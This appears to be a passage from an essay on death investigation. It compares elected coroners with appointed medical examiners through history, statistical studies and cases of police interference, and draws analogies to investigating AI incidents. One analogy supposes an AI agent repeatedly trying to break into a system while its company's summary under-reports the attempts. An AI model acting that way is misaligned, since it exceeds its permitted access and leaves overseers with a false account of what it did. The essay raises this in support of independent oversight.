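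Wallstein blamed the design of the office more than the men who held it. He wrote that an elected coroner combined "power, obscurity and irresponsibility". The coroner could decide whether a death looked like a crime, few voters knew who he was, and nobody supervised him, so favouritism and even extortion were easy. This is a serious objection to the idea that election makes an investigator accountable, because voters cannot punish misconduct they never hear about.

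Wallstein was not disinterested himself. He worked for a mayor whose office stood to gain the power to appoint the coroners' successor, and the doctors who advised him belonged to the profession that would fill the new posts. But other evidence, including Riordan's behaviour and the earlier indictments, supports his general account.

### The law of 1915 and the mayor who resisted it

The legislature abolished the city's coroners on April 14, 1915, effective January 1, 1918, so that those in office could finish their terms. It replaced them with a chief medical examiner, who had to be a doctor and a skilled pathologist. The mayor would appoint the examiner, but only from the city's civil service, which chose candidates by examination. The mayor could remove the examiner, but had to file written reasons and let the examiner answer them publicly.

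When someone in the city died violently, suspiciously, in prison, without a doctor's care, or suddenly while apparently healthy, the local police station had to notify the examiner's office at once. An examiner went to the body, took charge of it, questioned witnesses and wrote down the facts before leaving. If he thought an autopsy was necessary, he or a colleague performed it without asking a prosecutor's permission. The office had to send the district attorney copies of its records whenever a death showed signs of a crime, and open its other records to the public. But the examiner had to give the police any object that might help explain the death.

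The coroners fought the change, saying that they protected the people's rights, that a proper replacement would cost half a million dollars a year, and that medical schools were behind the plan because they wanted bodies to dissect. Opponents also sued, arguing that the law violated the state constitution's guarantee of local self-government, but New York's highest court rejected the claim. Pound (1917) wrote for the court in *Matter of Senior v. Boyle* that the coroner had ceased to be a constitutional office in 1894, and that the new examiner would use no jury, hold no inquest and issue no arrest warrants. Magistrates and prosecutors took over the coroners' legal work.

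By the time the office opened, Mitchel had lost an election to John Hylan, who disliked the reform. Hylan appointed Riordan, the coroner from the train crash, as chief medical examiner. He also tried to have the other candidates charged with a felony, because the civil service examination had required them to perform an autopsy. Overton-Hennessy and Brownlee report that Riordan lasted a month before state officials pressed Hylan into appointing Charles Norris, a pathologist who had trained in Vienna and Berlin. The law was meant to exclude men like Riordan, and the reform survived because there was an examination and officials outside city hall insisted on it. If the same holds for AI, a company or minister who appoints an investigator should have to choose from a list drawn up by someone else.

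Norris could reach his own findings, and they sometimes displeased the police or the families. In 1919 he ruled that John Lemke, a manufacturer's son, had killed himself, and he held to this although the family hired private detectives to look for a murderer. The next year he concluded from the powder pattern on the forehead of Joseph Elwell, a famous bridge player, that someone else had shot him. But Norris could not make anyone act on his findings, and it took six weeks and an army revolver expert to persuade the district attorney to treat Elwell's death as a homicide.

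Norris also could not control his budget. He wrote in 1920 that his office had started with about $65,000 a year less than the coroners had received. The smaller budget countered the warnings about cost but left him short of staff. During the influenza epidemic of 1918, Hylan refused him an extra pathologist. Norris twice resigned in protest at cuts. He said that he put $2,500 of his own money into the office every year, and depending on a director's private fortune makes a public office insecure, even when the director is honest.

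### Why the reform stalled

In 1928 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *The Coroner and the Medical Examiner*, which compared the two systems using surveys and other studies. It concluded that medical examiners were more efficient and cheaper, and recommended abolishing coroners. Reformers also wanted universities to run institutes of legal medicine like those in Europe. Essex County, New Jersey, which includes Newark, adopted a medical examiner in 1928, and in 1938 Maryland became the first state to create a statewide medical examiner system.

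The largest wave of change came later. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) counts twelve states that switched to medical examiners between 1960 and 1979, but only three between 1980 and 1999. It puts the total at 23 states and the District of Columbia as of March 2024. That may be too generous, because the 23 states in CDC's *Medicolegal Officers* are those that appoint their medical examiners or coroners, whichever they have:

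| How officials get the job | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Appointed medical examiners, coroners or both | 23, plus the District of Columbia |
| Elected coroners and appointed medical examiners | 11 |
| Some coroners elected, others appointed | 4 |
| Some medical examiners elected, others appointed | 12 |

These labels don't tell a reader much about how independent an office is. In three Hawaiian counties, the chief of police is automatically the coroner. In Nebraska, the job belongs to the elected county attorney, who also prosecutes crimes. In Texas, an elected justice of the peace may do it.

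The United States had about 2,000 medical examiner and coroner offices in 2018, according to the National Academies, and they accepted about 605,000 of the 1.3 million deaths referred to them. Estimates of the population under each system vary with the definition. Jentzen puts 60 per cent of Americans under medical examiners by the end of the twentieth century, while systems without coroners served about 48 per cent in the 1990s. Medical examiners were more common in cities than in rural areas. In the thirteen states with coroners in some counties and medical examiners in others, medical examiners covered only 8 per cent of counties but 43 per cent of the people.

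Money partly explains the split, because a rural county with few deaths cannot afford a modern mortuary and laboratory. Marcella Fierro, who ran Virginia's statewide system, told an Institute of Medicine workshop that the state spent only 79 cents per resident a year, but had relied on federal grants to get started, including $8 million in 1970 for laboratories (Fierro 2003, *Comparing Medical Examiner and Coroner Systems*). By 2003 the main federal programme offered Virginia less than $100,000, and the state decided that the money was not worth the work of applying.

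A county also has to find a forensic pathologist. Only about 500 practiced full-time in the United States in 2014, and The Pathologist, a professional magazine, reported in 2025 that 30 to 60 finish training each year. Several counties can share one, but then someone else, in many places still the coroner, has to attend the scene and deal with the family.

If a state's constitution establishes the office of coroner, lawmakers may have to amend it to change the system in even one county. New York City's reformers were lucky to avoid this problem in 1894. Politicians are also usually reluctant to abolish one another's jobs. Georgia's association of county commissioners passed a resolution to eliminate coroners as costly and inefficient, but the office remained. In 2018 California's governor vetoed a bill to require medical examiners in the largest counties, saying that local officials should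 decide. Critics in Cleveland had demanded a medical examiner by 1921, but the county kept its coroner until shortly before 2014.

Pathologists founded the National Association of Medical Examiners in 1966 partly to get rid of coroners. But its president, Kathryn Pinneri, told the Mississippi Center for Investigative Reporting that it is "irrational" to expect the country ever to abolish them completely (*Elected coroners lacking needed medical training make life and death decisions*).

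### The case for electing the investigator

Carl Parrott, a forensic pathologist and the elected coroner of Hamilton County, Ohio, gave the best defence of elected coroners at the 2003 workshop, although he thought the system worse overall. He said an elected coroner has the same standing as other local politicians, and so can resist their pressure and compete with them for money. An appointed examiner has to think about the officials who appointed them, one of whom may be responsible for the jail where a prisoner has just died. Coroners can also summon witnesses and hold inquests.

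Parrott still believed the disadvantages heavily outweighed these advantages. Coroners often lacked medical knowledge, and those who were also undertakers, prosecutors or sheriffs had conflicts of interest. An incompetent coroner could stay in office until voters noticed. Funding depended heavily on the county, and Parrott reported that some Ohio counties performed thirty times as many autopsies as others. He attributed this gap mainly to money, not to differences in how people had died.

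Randy Hanzlick, a medical examiner in Atlanta, and John Fudenberg, an assistant coroner in Las Vegas without a medical degree, are more sympathetic to coroners in *Coroner Versus Medical Examiner Systems* (2014). They argue that a good administrator can run the office while doctors do the medical work. They calculate that if fifty chief medical examiners each spend half their time on administration, the country loses the equivalent of twenty-five full-time pathologists, or about one in twenty of those it had. A public inquest can also make the investigation of a disputed death more transparent. And appointing medical examiners does not remove politics or conflicts of interest. For example, a medical examiner employed by a medical school may have to investigate a death at its hospital.

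Hanzlick and Fudenberg add that critics of coroners have mostly been doctors and lawyers. The National Academy of Sciences committee that recommended replacing coroners in 2009 included medical examiners but no coroner, though it did hear from one. Hanzlick and Fudenberg list scandals under both systems, including misidentified bodies, missed homicides and misspent public money. They usually blame the people involved rather than the type of system. Their list cannot show whether one system fails more often than the other.

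That committee had identified the coroner system's weakest point as the coroner's power to decide against a doctor's findings. Hanzlick and Fudenberg reply that coroners must not ignore medical advice and that, in their experience, they do so less often now. But an office still needs a rule for when it happens. A coroner's independence from the county board does not protect pathologists from interference by the coroner. In San Joaquin County, California, for example, pathologists accused the sheriff-coroner of interfering with their findings.

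Election also protects a coroner's independence less than it seems to. In Cleveland in 1921, no official could simply dismiss the coroner, but the county commissioners hired his staff and set the fees for autopsies, and the county prosecutor decided which bodies were autopsied. Voters are meant to provide the remaining check, but they seldom know enough to do so. Martin, Bozlak and Park (2017) observed in *Ballot Watch* that in New York State, where some counties still elect coroners, there was little public discussion of the candidates in the 2017 elections or of why the office was elective.

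Fierro's answer was to move the work to the state so that it would not depend on a county's politics or budget. After investigations found that abuse had led to preventable deaths in Virginia's state mental institutions, the legislature also required that every death there go automatically to a medical examiner, so the institutions' managers no longer decide which deaths an outsider reviews. A state examiner still answers to the state that runs those institutions, so the danger of dismissal remains.

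## Do appointed investigators report deaths more accurately than elected ones?

Statistical comparisons show better than lists of scandals whether elected coroners or appointed medical examiners fail more often. The best estimates are that counties with elected coroners record roughly 5 to 12 per cent fewer suicides than otherwise similar counties with medical examiners, probably in part because elected coroners miss more of them. But nobody knows the true number of suicides, so researchers cannot check this directly. In 2025 the National Academies were still urging the profession to establish how accurate its findings are.

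To rule a death a suicide, an investigator needs evidence that the person meant to die, and there is often very little. *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths* found that fewer than a third of recorded suicides in a national database had an authenticated note, an earlier attempt or a diagnosed mood disorder. Investigators tend to classify doubtful cases as accidents or "undetermined". Missed suicides are therefore a much bigger problem than deaths wrongly ruled suicides, according to *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note*. Researchers compare counties that should have similar suicide rates and treat a low count as a sign of missed cases. This works only if they account for everything else that makes rates differ between counties.

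### Suicides in 2,788 counties

Klugman, Condran and Wray (2013) made the most detailed comparison in *The Role of Medicolegal Systems in Producing Geographic Variation in Suicide Rates*. They used death records from 1999 to 2002 for 2,788 American counties, of which 1,036 had a medical examiner, 1,578 an elected coroner and 174 an appointed coroner. They left out Texas and Minnesota because they could not tell clearly which official had jurisdiction there. They assigned each death to the county where it happened, since that county's investigator usually rules on it.

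Before any adjustment, medical examiner counties recorded 5.8 suicides a year per 100,000 women aged 15 and over, and elected coroner counties recorded 4.9. But the two groups of counties differ in other ways that affect suicide. The researchers adjusted for these with negative binomial regression, a method for counting rare events that vary from place to place more than chance alone would produce. The model starts from the number of people in a county and multiplies the expected suicide rate by a factor for each of the county's characteristics. One of those characteristics is the type of investigator. The others include:

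- poverty, income, schooling and unemployment;
- the shares of people who had never married, were divorced, lived alone or had moved recently;
- age, race, the number of children per woman, and membership of Catholic and evangelical churches;
- population, region, and whether the county was urban or rural;
- the availability of guns, estimated from the share of suicides in the state that involved one.

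With all of this held constant, the recorded suicide rate was 11.5% lower for women and 6.2% lower for men under an elected coroner than under a medical examiner. If the whole gap is misreporting, elected coroners would record those shares of suicides as something else. More of the missing suicides would be men's, because men kill themselves far more often. In an average county, the model predicts 27.66 recorded suicides per 100,000 men under a medical examiner and 25.94 under an elected coroner. For women, it predicts 5.26 and 4.66.

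The gap also varied with the method of suicide. Among women, elected coroners recorded 18 per cent fewer non-gun suicides but almost the same number of gun suicides. An overdose or a drowning is easier to call an accident than a gunshot wound to the head, so we would expect this pattern if coroners were giving families the benefit of the doubt. Among men, the gap was about 9 per cent for non-gun suicides and 5 per cent for gun suicides. These figures depend somewhat on how the researchers measured gun ownership. When they used a household survey instead, the overall gap shrank to about 10 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men, and the gap in men's gun suicides disappeared.

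If coroners mislabel suicides, those deaths should be recorded under other causes. Klugman and colleagues looked for this and found only weak evidence. Among women, elected coroners recorded 0.53 fewer non-gun suicides and 0.56 more deaths from illness per 100,000. But illness kills about 1,000 in every 100,000 women of these ages each year, so a difference of half a death could easily be chance. The researchers replied that statistical significance mattered less because they had counted whole populations, not samples. That is not very persuasive, because the number of deaths in a small county still fluctuates from year to year.

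Elected coroners also recorded fewer accidental deaths in the category that includes overdoses, falls and drownings, by 0.9 per 100,000 for women and 3.2 for men. If they were recording suicides as accidents, these numbers should have been higher. The researchers acknowledged that some unmeasured difference might lower both suicides and accidents in counties with elected coroners, and that they could not prove misreporting.

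### Election or medical training?

Appointed coroners recorded only 1 or 2 per cent fewer suicides than medical examiners. Training might explain why the difference was so small, since 70 per cent of the counties with appointed coroners required them to be doctors, compared with 4 per cent of those with elected coroners. The researchers therefore grouped coroners by both selection and training, and compared each group with medical examiners.

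| Type of coroner | Recorded suicides, women | Recorded suicides, men |
|---|---|---|
| Elected, need not be a doctor | 11% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Elected, must be a doctor | 14% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Appointed, need not be a doctor | 8% fewer (could be chance) | 1% more (could be chance) |
| Appointed, must be a doctor | 3% more (could be chance) | 2% fewer (could be chance) |

Elected doctors did no better than elected laymen, so how officials get the job seems to matter more than medical training. Klugman said in *Elected coroners report fewer suicides than appointed counterparts* (American Medical News, 2011) that elected coroners would be "worried about antagonizing local community stakeholders who might badmouth them". If the same holds for AI incidents, technical skill would not protect investigators from pressure when their jobs depend on people who dislike their findings.

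The table draws on a narrow set of counties, though. Ninety-six per cent of the appointed coroner counties were in the Midwest and none were in the South. Only about sixty counties in the study required an elected coroner to be a doctor. A practice specific to one or two states, such as a strict instruction from a state health department, could produce much of the pattern.

An older study, Pescosolido and Mendelsohn's *Social Causation or Social Construction of Suicide?* (1986), found no such pattern. It examined suicides by white Americans in 1970 and 1971, using groups of counties and separate rates for each combination of age and sex. The type of investigator usually made no clear difference. Elected officials recorded fewer suicides among men aged 18 to 24, but coroners as a group recorded more than medical examiners did among those men, women aged 25 to 44, and people over 65. With so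 many groups tested, a few will differ by chance, so these results do not strongly support either system.

The sociologist Stefan Timmermans, who observed medical examiners at work, thought the coroners' higher suicide counts were real. He argued in 2005 that medical examiners under-record suicide to protect their professional authority. A family that disputes a suicide ruling can embarrass the office, but few people complain when the office calls a suicide an accident. So medical examiners demand strong physical evidence of suicide and give little weight to what the dead person had said or tried before. Their skill also lets them find diseases that could explain the death instead. Timmermans expected them to miss women's suicides in particular, because women more often take overdoses.

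Klugman and colleagues found the opposite in exactly those deaths, which is strong evidence against Timmermans's prediction about coroners. The finding is not evidence against his account of medical examiners. Medical examiners may well miss many suicides for the reasons he gave, and elected coroners may miss even more for other reasons.

Appointed coroners also face pressure from families. Local authorities appoint the coroners in England and Wales. *Electoral Accountability and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Duffin Wong, Olson and Reeves, 2024) cites research showing that families there often object to a finding of suicide and that coroners often respond with an open verdict, which leaves the question undecided. Some of the British and Australian coroners interviewed for that research described their role as "pastoral".

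Two offices of the same type can also classify the same kind of death very differently. Rockett, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) published state figures for drug deaths from 2008 to 2010 in a correction to *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States*. Maryland and Massachusetts both have a statewide medical examiner, and both had about 12 drug deaths a year per 100,000 people, excluding homicides. Maryland's office classed 9.9 of the 12 as undetermined, while the Massachusetts office classed 0.6 as undetermined and 10.1 as accidents. The quality of laboratory work can hardly explain this difference, since at least 97 per cent of the certificates in each state named a specific drug. Comparing the two states' accident figures would therefore mostly measure office policy.

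### What happened when states changed systems

Comparing counties at a single point in time can't rule out hidden differences between them. *The Political Economy of Death* (Fernandez 2018), a conference paper, avoids part of this problem by following the fifty states from 1968 to 2016, when some of them changed systems. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that switched with the change over the same years in states that did not. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between states, such as the high suicide rate in the Rocky Mountains, and of national trends that affect every state equally.

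Suicides' share of violent deaths rose by about 16 per cent after a state adopted a centralised medical examiner system, compared with states that had only county coroners. Accidents fell by about 4 per cent, and homicides did not clearly change. This looks much more like relabelling than the county figures do, because accidents fell as suicides rose. Suicides without a gun again accounted for most of the difference, rising by about 24 per cent.

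Two other results complicate the case against elections. States that kept their county coroners but added a state medical examiner, who could perform autopsies and give an opinion, recorded about 8 per cent more suicides and nearly 3 per cent fewer accidents. The coroners still made the final ruling, and most were still elected. Their findings may have changed because they could now get an autopsy and an expert's opinion. These states performed about 13 per cent more autopsies as a share of violent deaths, though that estimate is imprecise.

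As county-appointed medical examiners came to cover more of a state's population, suicides did not clearly rise as a share of violent deaths. Suicides per capita did rise, but so did accidental deaths. This suggests that those places had more violent deaths or recorded them more thoroughly, rather than simply relabeling accidents as suicides. Laws requiring coroners to take training courses had no clear effect on recorded suicides or accidents.

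Fernandez's method has its own weakness, because states do not change systems at random. A legislature that creates a medical examiner's office may also build a laboratory, raise salaries and write new rules about which deaths the police must report. The estimated effect of the new system would then include the effects of those other changes. Many states also switched before 1980, so the data contain few years from before their switches. When Fernandez added the unemployment rate, which was available only from 1976, the estimate for centralised systems stayed about as large but became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

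### When voters have a view about the cause

Few voters care how a coroner classifies a stranger's overdose, but COVID-19 deaths were a political issue because many Republicans doubted that the disease was as deadly as officials reported. In Cape Girardeau County, Missouri, which gave Donald Trump over 71 per cent of its vote in 2020, the newly elected coroner said in 2021 that he "doesn't do COVID deaths". He required families to produce a recent positive test, contrary to federal guidance, and attributed no deaths to the virus that year.

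Duffin Wong and colleagues tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. For each county, they divided estimated excess deaths (deaths from natural causes beyond the number expected from earlier years) by recorded COVID-19 deaths from early 2020 to August 2022. A ratio of 1 means the two figures match, and a higher ratio suggests that certifiers missed some COVID-19 deaths. The researchers then compared the ratio with the county's vote in the 2016 presidential election.

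In the fullest version of the model, politics made almost no difference to the ratio in counties where officials appointed the investigator. In counties where voters elected the investigator, the ratio rose with the Republican vote. The model's figures imply that a county with an elected coroner and an 80 per cent Republican vote would have a ratio 0.36 higher than one with a 40 per cent Republican vote, or 36 more unexplained excess deaths for every 100 that the county attributed to COVID-19. The predicted ratio was close to 1 in evenly divided counties and below 1 in strongly Democratic ones, so electing investigators seems to have shifted the record towards local opinion in both Republican and Democratic counties.

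This finding is more fragile than the one about suicide. The difference between elected and appointed investigators became clear only after the researchers adjusted for age, race, income and similar factors, and it lost statistical significance when they replaced voting results with a measure of political ideology. Statewide medical examiner systems showed no less political influence than the rest of the country, which is hard to explain if appointment protects death records from politics. Coroners and medical examiners also investigate only about a fifth of all deaths. Doctors certify most of the others, and the data do not show who signed which certificates. Some excess deaths were not from COVID-19 but occurred because people avoided hospitals or could not get treatment.

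### Killings by police

In the cases so far, the pressure on investigators came from families and voters. When police officers kill someone, the pressure may come from people the investigator works with every week, which is closer to the position of an AI company's own staff. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), published in the *Lancet*, estimated that American police killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018. It also estimated that the national statistics, which the government compiles from death certificates, left out 17,100 of these deaths, or 55.5 per cent.

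The researchers compared the official figures with three databases compiled by journalists and activists from news reports and public records. They treated the *Guardian*'s database, The Counted, as the most reliable. It covered only 2015 and 2016, so they used the years when the databases overlapped to estimate how many deaths each source missed in each state. They then applied these corrections to the official figures back to 1980. The national total for recent years is therefore solid, but the accuracy of the 1980s figures depends on whether certifiers missed deaths then in much the same way as they did thirty years later.

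Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, had reached nearly the same answer for 2015 using a different method. They matched the names in The Counted with death certificates and used the overlap to estimate how many deaths were missing from both. They estimated a total of about 1,166 deaths, of which the official statistics captured 524 and The Counted captured 1,086.

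Many of the police killings missing from the official count are recorded as ordinary homicides. A death certificate has a box where the certifier describes how the injury occurred. If the entry reads "shot by another person" without saying that the person was a police officer, the clerks and software that code the certificate will not count the death as a killing by police. The form has no instruction to mention the police. Some certifiers may not know that they should, and others may prefer not to. Coding mistakes add to the undercount. A coroner can therefore correctly rule a death a homicide and still contribute to the undercount.

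Rulings are more open to doubt when police used force but did not shoot. *Mortality Classification for Deaths With Nonfirearm Force by Police, 2012-2021* examined 940 people who died after officers used force other than gunfire on them, such as restraint or a Taser. Certifiers classed 268 of the deaths as homicides. In 540 cases, the statements of cause and manner of death did not mention force. Force may not have caused all of these deaths, but someone reading a certificate that omits it has no reason to ask whether it did.

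The *Lancet* study did not compare elected with appointed investigators, but its ranking of states offers a hint. The official statistics missed the smallest share of police killings in Maryland (16 per cent), Utah, New Mexico, Massachusetts and Oregon, all of which have a statewide medical examiner. In four of the five worst states (Wyoming, Alabama, Louisiana and Nebraska), elected officials do much or all of the work of death investigations. But the worst state, Oklahoma, also has a statewide medical examiner, and the statistics missed 84 per cent of police killings there.

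Even Maryland's figure calls for caution, because a later audit disputed dozens of its medical examiners' rulings on deaths after restraint. Most people killed by police die of gunshot wounds, so an office can record nearly all of the shootings correctly and still get harder cases wrong, such as deaths after restraint.

### Size, region and money

Nobody has assigned elected and appointed investigators to counties at random, and the places that chose each kind already differed. In the Temple study, medical examiner counties averaged about 144,000 people, compared with 62,000 for counties with elected coroners. More than half of the medical examiner counties were in the South. The researchers adjusted for population and region, but adjustment becomes guesswork where the two groups hardly overlap, such as among large cities or remote rural counties.

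They had no measure of what each office spent. Fernandez cites a survey in which county medical examiners' offices had an average annual budget of $715,000 and coroners' offices had $225,000. An investigator who cannot pay for a toxicology test will miss some overdoses, whether appointed or elected.

Money probably also affects the comparison in *Adjudicating Death* (Choi and Gulati, 2017). The paper found that offices in states with elected coroners were less likely to be accredited by the main national organisations, and that those states had more litigation over autopsies. Accreditation shows that an office has proper staff, premises and procedures, which cost money, but it does not show that the office's rulings are right. One accrediting body, the National Association of Medical Examiners, is also not neutral about coroners. The extra lawsuits might mean that autopsies in those states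 are worse, or only that people there sue more readily. Choi and Gulati called their tests preliminary.

They also found some evidence that states with a stronger preference for direct democracy, judged by how they chose their supreme court judges, were less likely to give up elected coroners. Political culture may therefore influence both a state's choice of system and how its people talk about suicide, drugs or the police. None of the suicide studies measured political culture.

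The gap of 5 to 12 per cent in recorded suicides is best read as a rough upper limit on the effect of election itself in an average county. Election probably causes some of the gap, because elected doctors in the Temple study recorded no more suicides than elected laymen did. Money and access to experts probably explain some of it too, because recorded suicides rose in Fernandez's data when states gave their elected coroners a medical examiner to consult. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of election on rulings about deaths caused by police, where an official's independence matters most.

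A better test would be to give the same case files to several investigators who did not know the original ruling. Clarke-Finnegan and Fahy tried something similar in 1983 with death records from County Galway in Ireland, and counted 2.8 times as many probable suicides as the official figure. If American records are even half as incomplete, the number of suicides missed by either elected or appointed investigators is far larger than the difference between the two groups.

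## How have police and officials interfered with death investigations?

Statistics on thousands of deaths cannot show whether anyone pressured the investigator in a particular case. Four cases with unusually full records provide better evidence: San Joaquin County in California, the police raid that killed Fred Hampton in Chicago, Steve Biko's death in South African custody, and the Hillsborough stadium disaster in England. In each, investigators received police evidence that was false, edited or missing something important. Courts have seldom established who was to blame.

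### San Joaquin County: the sheriff's last word

In late 2017, the two forensic pathologists who performed autopsies for San Joaquin County resigned within about a week of each other. Bennet Omalu, famous for identifying a brain disease in American football players, and Susan Parson accused the sheriff-coroner, Steve Moore, of interfering with their work, especially when someone had died in an encounter with police. The public broadcaster KQED obtained more than 100 pages of their memos, emails and letters, and reported the main accusations in *Autopsy Doctor Resigns, Says Sheriff Overrode Death Findings to Protect Officers*.

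Under California law, the pathologist determined the cause of a death, and the sheriff-coroner, who needed no medical training, certified the manner. A bill, SB 1189, would have given pathologists both decisions, but legislators removed that provision after the state's associations of sheriffs and coroners objected. The version that took effect in January 2017 required only that the sheriff decide the manner "in consultation with" the pathologist. Moore could therefore listen to Omalu's opinion that officers had killed a man and still lawfully write "accident" on the death certificate. He told KQED that he did not have to explain such decisions to the doctors.

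The best-documented case began in July 2008, when Daniel Humphreys crashed his motorcycle on a Stockton freeway while fleeing from a California Highway Patrol officer. The officer then shocked him with a Taser, and Humphreys died there. Omalu later testified in the family's lawsuit that a sheriff's deputy had told him the officer fired the Taser twice, according to KQED's *The Officer Tased Him 31 Times*. The weapon records each discharge automatically, so Omalu asked for the printout. He said he kept his file open for six months, but nobody gave him the printout. He attributed the death to a head injury from the crash and advised Moore that it was an accident.

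Two years later a deputy district attorney asked Omalu whether he had ever seen the printout, and faxed him a copy. The officer had fired 31 times, giving Humphreys two and a half minutes of electric current. Omalu changed the cause of death to repeated electric shock and advised that the manner was homicide, but Moore left the manner as an accident.

The printout existed, but the pathologist did his work without it. It is much less certain who kept it from him and why. The family's lawyer said the Highway Patrol printed it the day after the death, and an unnamed source close to the sheriff's office told KQED that the sheriff had access to it from that day. Omalu alleged that the sheriff withheld it deliberately. No court decided the question, because the state settled the lawsuit for $1 million in 2015. The prosecutor who had faxed the printout, by then the district attorney, concluded that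 there was too little evidence to charge the officer and that the use of force was justified.

In the later cases, the dispute was about the ruling itself. Abelino Cordova-Cuevas died in a confrontation with Stockton police in March 2016. Omalu found that he had died of asphyxiation and blunt force and called it a homicide, but Moore certified it as an accident. According to Omalu's notes, Moore asked him in August 2017 to change his findings in a case the office had closed the year before, that of Samuel Augustine, who had died of brain and spinal injuries during an arrest.

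Moore denied interfering and said he had never changed a cause of death. That may be true, but the main complaint was about the manner of death. Omalu believed that Moore regarded every death involving officers as an accident because the officers had not meant to kill. Hanzlick, the Atlanta medical examiner, told KQED that sheriff-coroners quite often consider an officer's intent. Pathologists do not, so some of Moore's rulings could reflect a sincere disagreement about what "homicide" means.

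The death of Filiberto Valencia is harder to explain that way. Omalu wrote that Moore first wanted to call it an accident "since officers were involved", and accepted "homicide" only after learning that civilians had also beaten Valencia. Moore then allegedly asked him to write that the civilians, not the police, had caused the death. If Omalu's note is accurate, the ruling depended on who would be blamed, but the note is only his own account of the conversation.

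Moore also controlled the doctors' working conditions. Parson listed 16 cases that had waited for months because deputies had not sent her the reports she needed. Omalu said Moore reprimanded him for refusing to cut the hands off a body for fingerprinting, a procedure Moore defended as necessary to identify badly decomposed remains. Only the voters could remove Moore, and they did in 2018, after the resignations made the dispute public.

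An outside investigator of an AI incident could be in Omalu's position if a company described an agent's actions but did not supply the tool logs. If the company's summary mentioned two attempts to break into a system, the investigator would have no reason to suspect that the agent had made 31.

### Chicago: the prosecutor who ordered the raid

Edward Hanrahan, the elected State's Attorney of Cook County, ordered a 1969 police raid in Chicago and was also in charge of prosecuting the people who survived it. Before dawn on December 4, fourteen police officers assigned to him went to an apartment used by the Black Panther Party, a Black revolutionary organisation. Seven covered the doors and seven went in, according to Judge Swygert's opinion in *Hampton v. Hanrahan* (1979). Gunfire killed Fred Hampton, the party's 21-year-old chairman in Illinois, and Mark Clark, another local leader, and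 wounded four other people. Police arrested all seven survivors, and Hanrahan's office charged them.

The officers said the Panthers had attacked them as they tried to enter. A special coroner's jury heard evidence for twelve days and ruled the killings justifiable (Reuters, *Black Panthers Commemorate First Anniversary of Raid*, 1970). The inquest was public, but the two sides could not take part on equal terms. Any survivor who testified would have risked helping Hanrahan's prosecution, while the officers had every reason to give their account.

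A federal grand jury then compared that story with the bullet holes and cartridge cases. It counted between 83 and 90 police shots and at most one from the Panthers, according to The Nation's *Was Fred Hampton Executed?* If Clark fired that one shot, he apparently did so after a bullet hit him in the heart. The grand jury referred to an "irreconcilable disparity" between the officers' accounts and the physical evidence, Time reported in 1970. This was also a severe criticism of the inquest, because its verdict made little sense without the gun battle the officers had described.

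The grand jury also said the police department's internal inquiry was so deficient that it suggested deliberate wrongdoing. But the grand jury indicted nobody, and it could not fully reconstruct what had happened because the survivors refused to testify.

The crime laboratory belonged to the same police department as the raiders. It issued a report that Roos, on History.com, calls false, and ballistics experts later contradicted it by finding that all but one of the bullets had come from police weapons. But the police had left the apartment unsealed, so the Panthers' lawyers could collect evidence there, and thousands of Chicagoans walked through and looked at the walls. The officers' account would have been much harder to challenge if the police had kept the building closed.

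A special county grand jury later accused Hanrahan of conspiring to obstruct justice by covering up for the police and interfering with the survivors' defence. A judge kept the charge secret for months before Time and other publications could report it in 1971. Another judge acquitted Hanrahan and his thirteen co-defendants in 1972.

The families' civil case revealed a possible motive unknown to the coroner's jury. An FBI informant had supplied a floor plan of the apartment before the raid. Taylor and Elson (2009), in *The Assassination of Fred Hampton*, go further, saying that the FBI orchestrated the raid. Both are lawyers at the People's Law Office, which represented the plaintiffs. The firm also says that the federal appeal court found "substantial evidence" in 1979 of a conspiracy between the FBI, Hanrahan and the police to murder Hampton. But the court was deciding whether a jury should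 hear the claim, and it did not rule that the conspiracy had existed. No jury ever decided the claim, because the defendants later settled for $1.85 million without admitting liability.

### Steve Biko: a false date

Steve Biko, the founder of South Africa's Black Consciousness Movement, was a leading opponent of apartheid, the system of white minority rule. Police arrested him at a roadblock in August 1977, and the Security Branch, the political police, interrogated him in Port Elizabeth. In September they drove him 1,200 kilometres to Pretoria, unconscious, naked and shackled in the back of a Land Rover. He died there on September 12, aged 30. Two days later the police minister announced that Biko had died of a hunger strike.

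The autopsy ruled that out by identifying a brain injury. At the inquest in November, the officers said Biko had hit his head on a wall during a scuffle. The magistrate, Marthinus Prins, believed them and also cleared the doctors who had treated Biko. The regional attorney general then declined to prosecute anyone, according to South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (NPA, 2025).

Twenty years later, five of the officers applied for amnesty to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era. Harold Snyman, who had led the interrogation, admitted that he had lied to the inquest, according to reports by the South African Press Association (SAPA, 1997). He had testified that the scuffle happened on September 7, a few hours before a doctor came, but it happened on the morning of September 6. The false date hid the fact that the police had left a man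 with a serious brain injury chained upright to a gate for most of a day before getting him medical help.

Snyman said that the regional security police chief, Piet Goosen, had organised the cover-up, and that the police had wanted to avoid embarrassing the government and scaring off foreign investors. Goosen had died by then. All five applicants admitted submitting false affidavits.

Two of the country's best lawyers, Sydney Kentridge and George Bizos, represented Biko's family at the inquest and told the magistrate that the police were lying. Pathologists had also provided good medical evidence, recording the brain injury and many bruises and abrasions, including a mark on the back that Bizos later linked to a beating with a hosepipe. The inquest failed because the suspects were the only surviving witnesses to the injury, they had agreed on a story, and the magistrate accepted it.

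The amnesty hearings did not settle what had happened in the interrogation room either. An applicant had to make a full disclosure and show a political motive, so the officers had reason to confess to something but also to describe it favourably. They admitted that the date they had given was false but maintained that there had been a scuffle. Biko's widow, Ntsiki, thought that Snyman was lying more than he had in 1977. The commission said in its *TRC Amnesty Decision on Death of Steve Biko* (1999) that four of the officers had given a version "so improbable and contradictory that it had to be rejected as false".

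The fifth applicant, Gideon Nieuwoudt, admitted hitting Biko with a hosepipe. A separate panel refused him amnesty because the killing had no political objective, and said it did not need to decide whether he had told the whole truth (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 1998). The NPA's later summary does not make this distinction, and says the commission refused all five partly because their evidence was contradictory. No court has convicted anyone of killing Biko.

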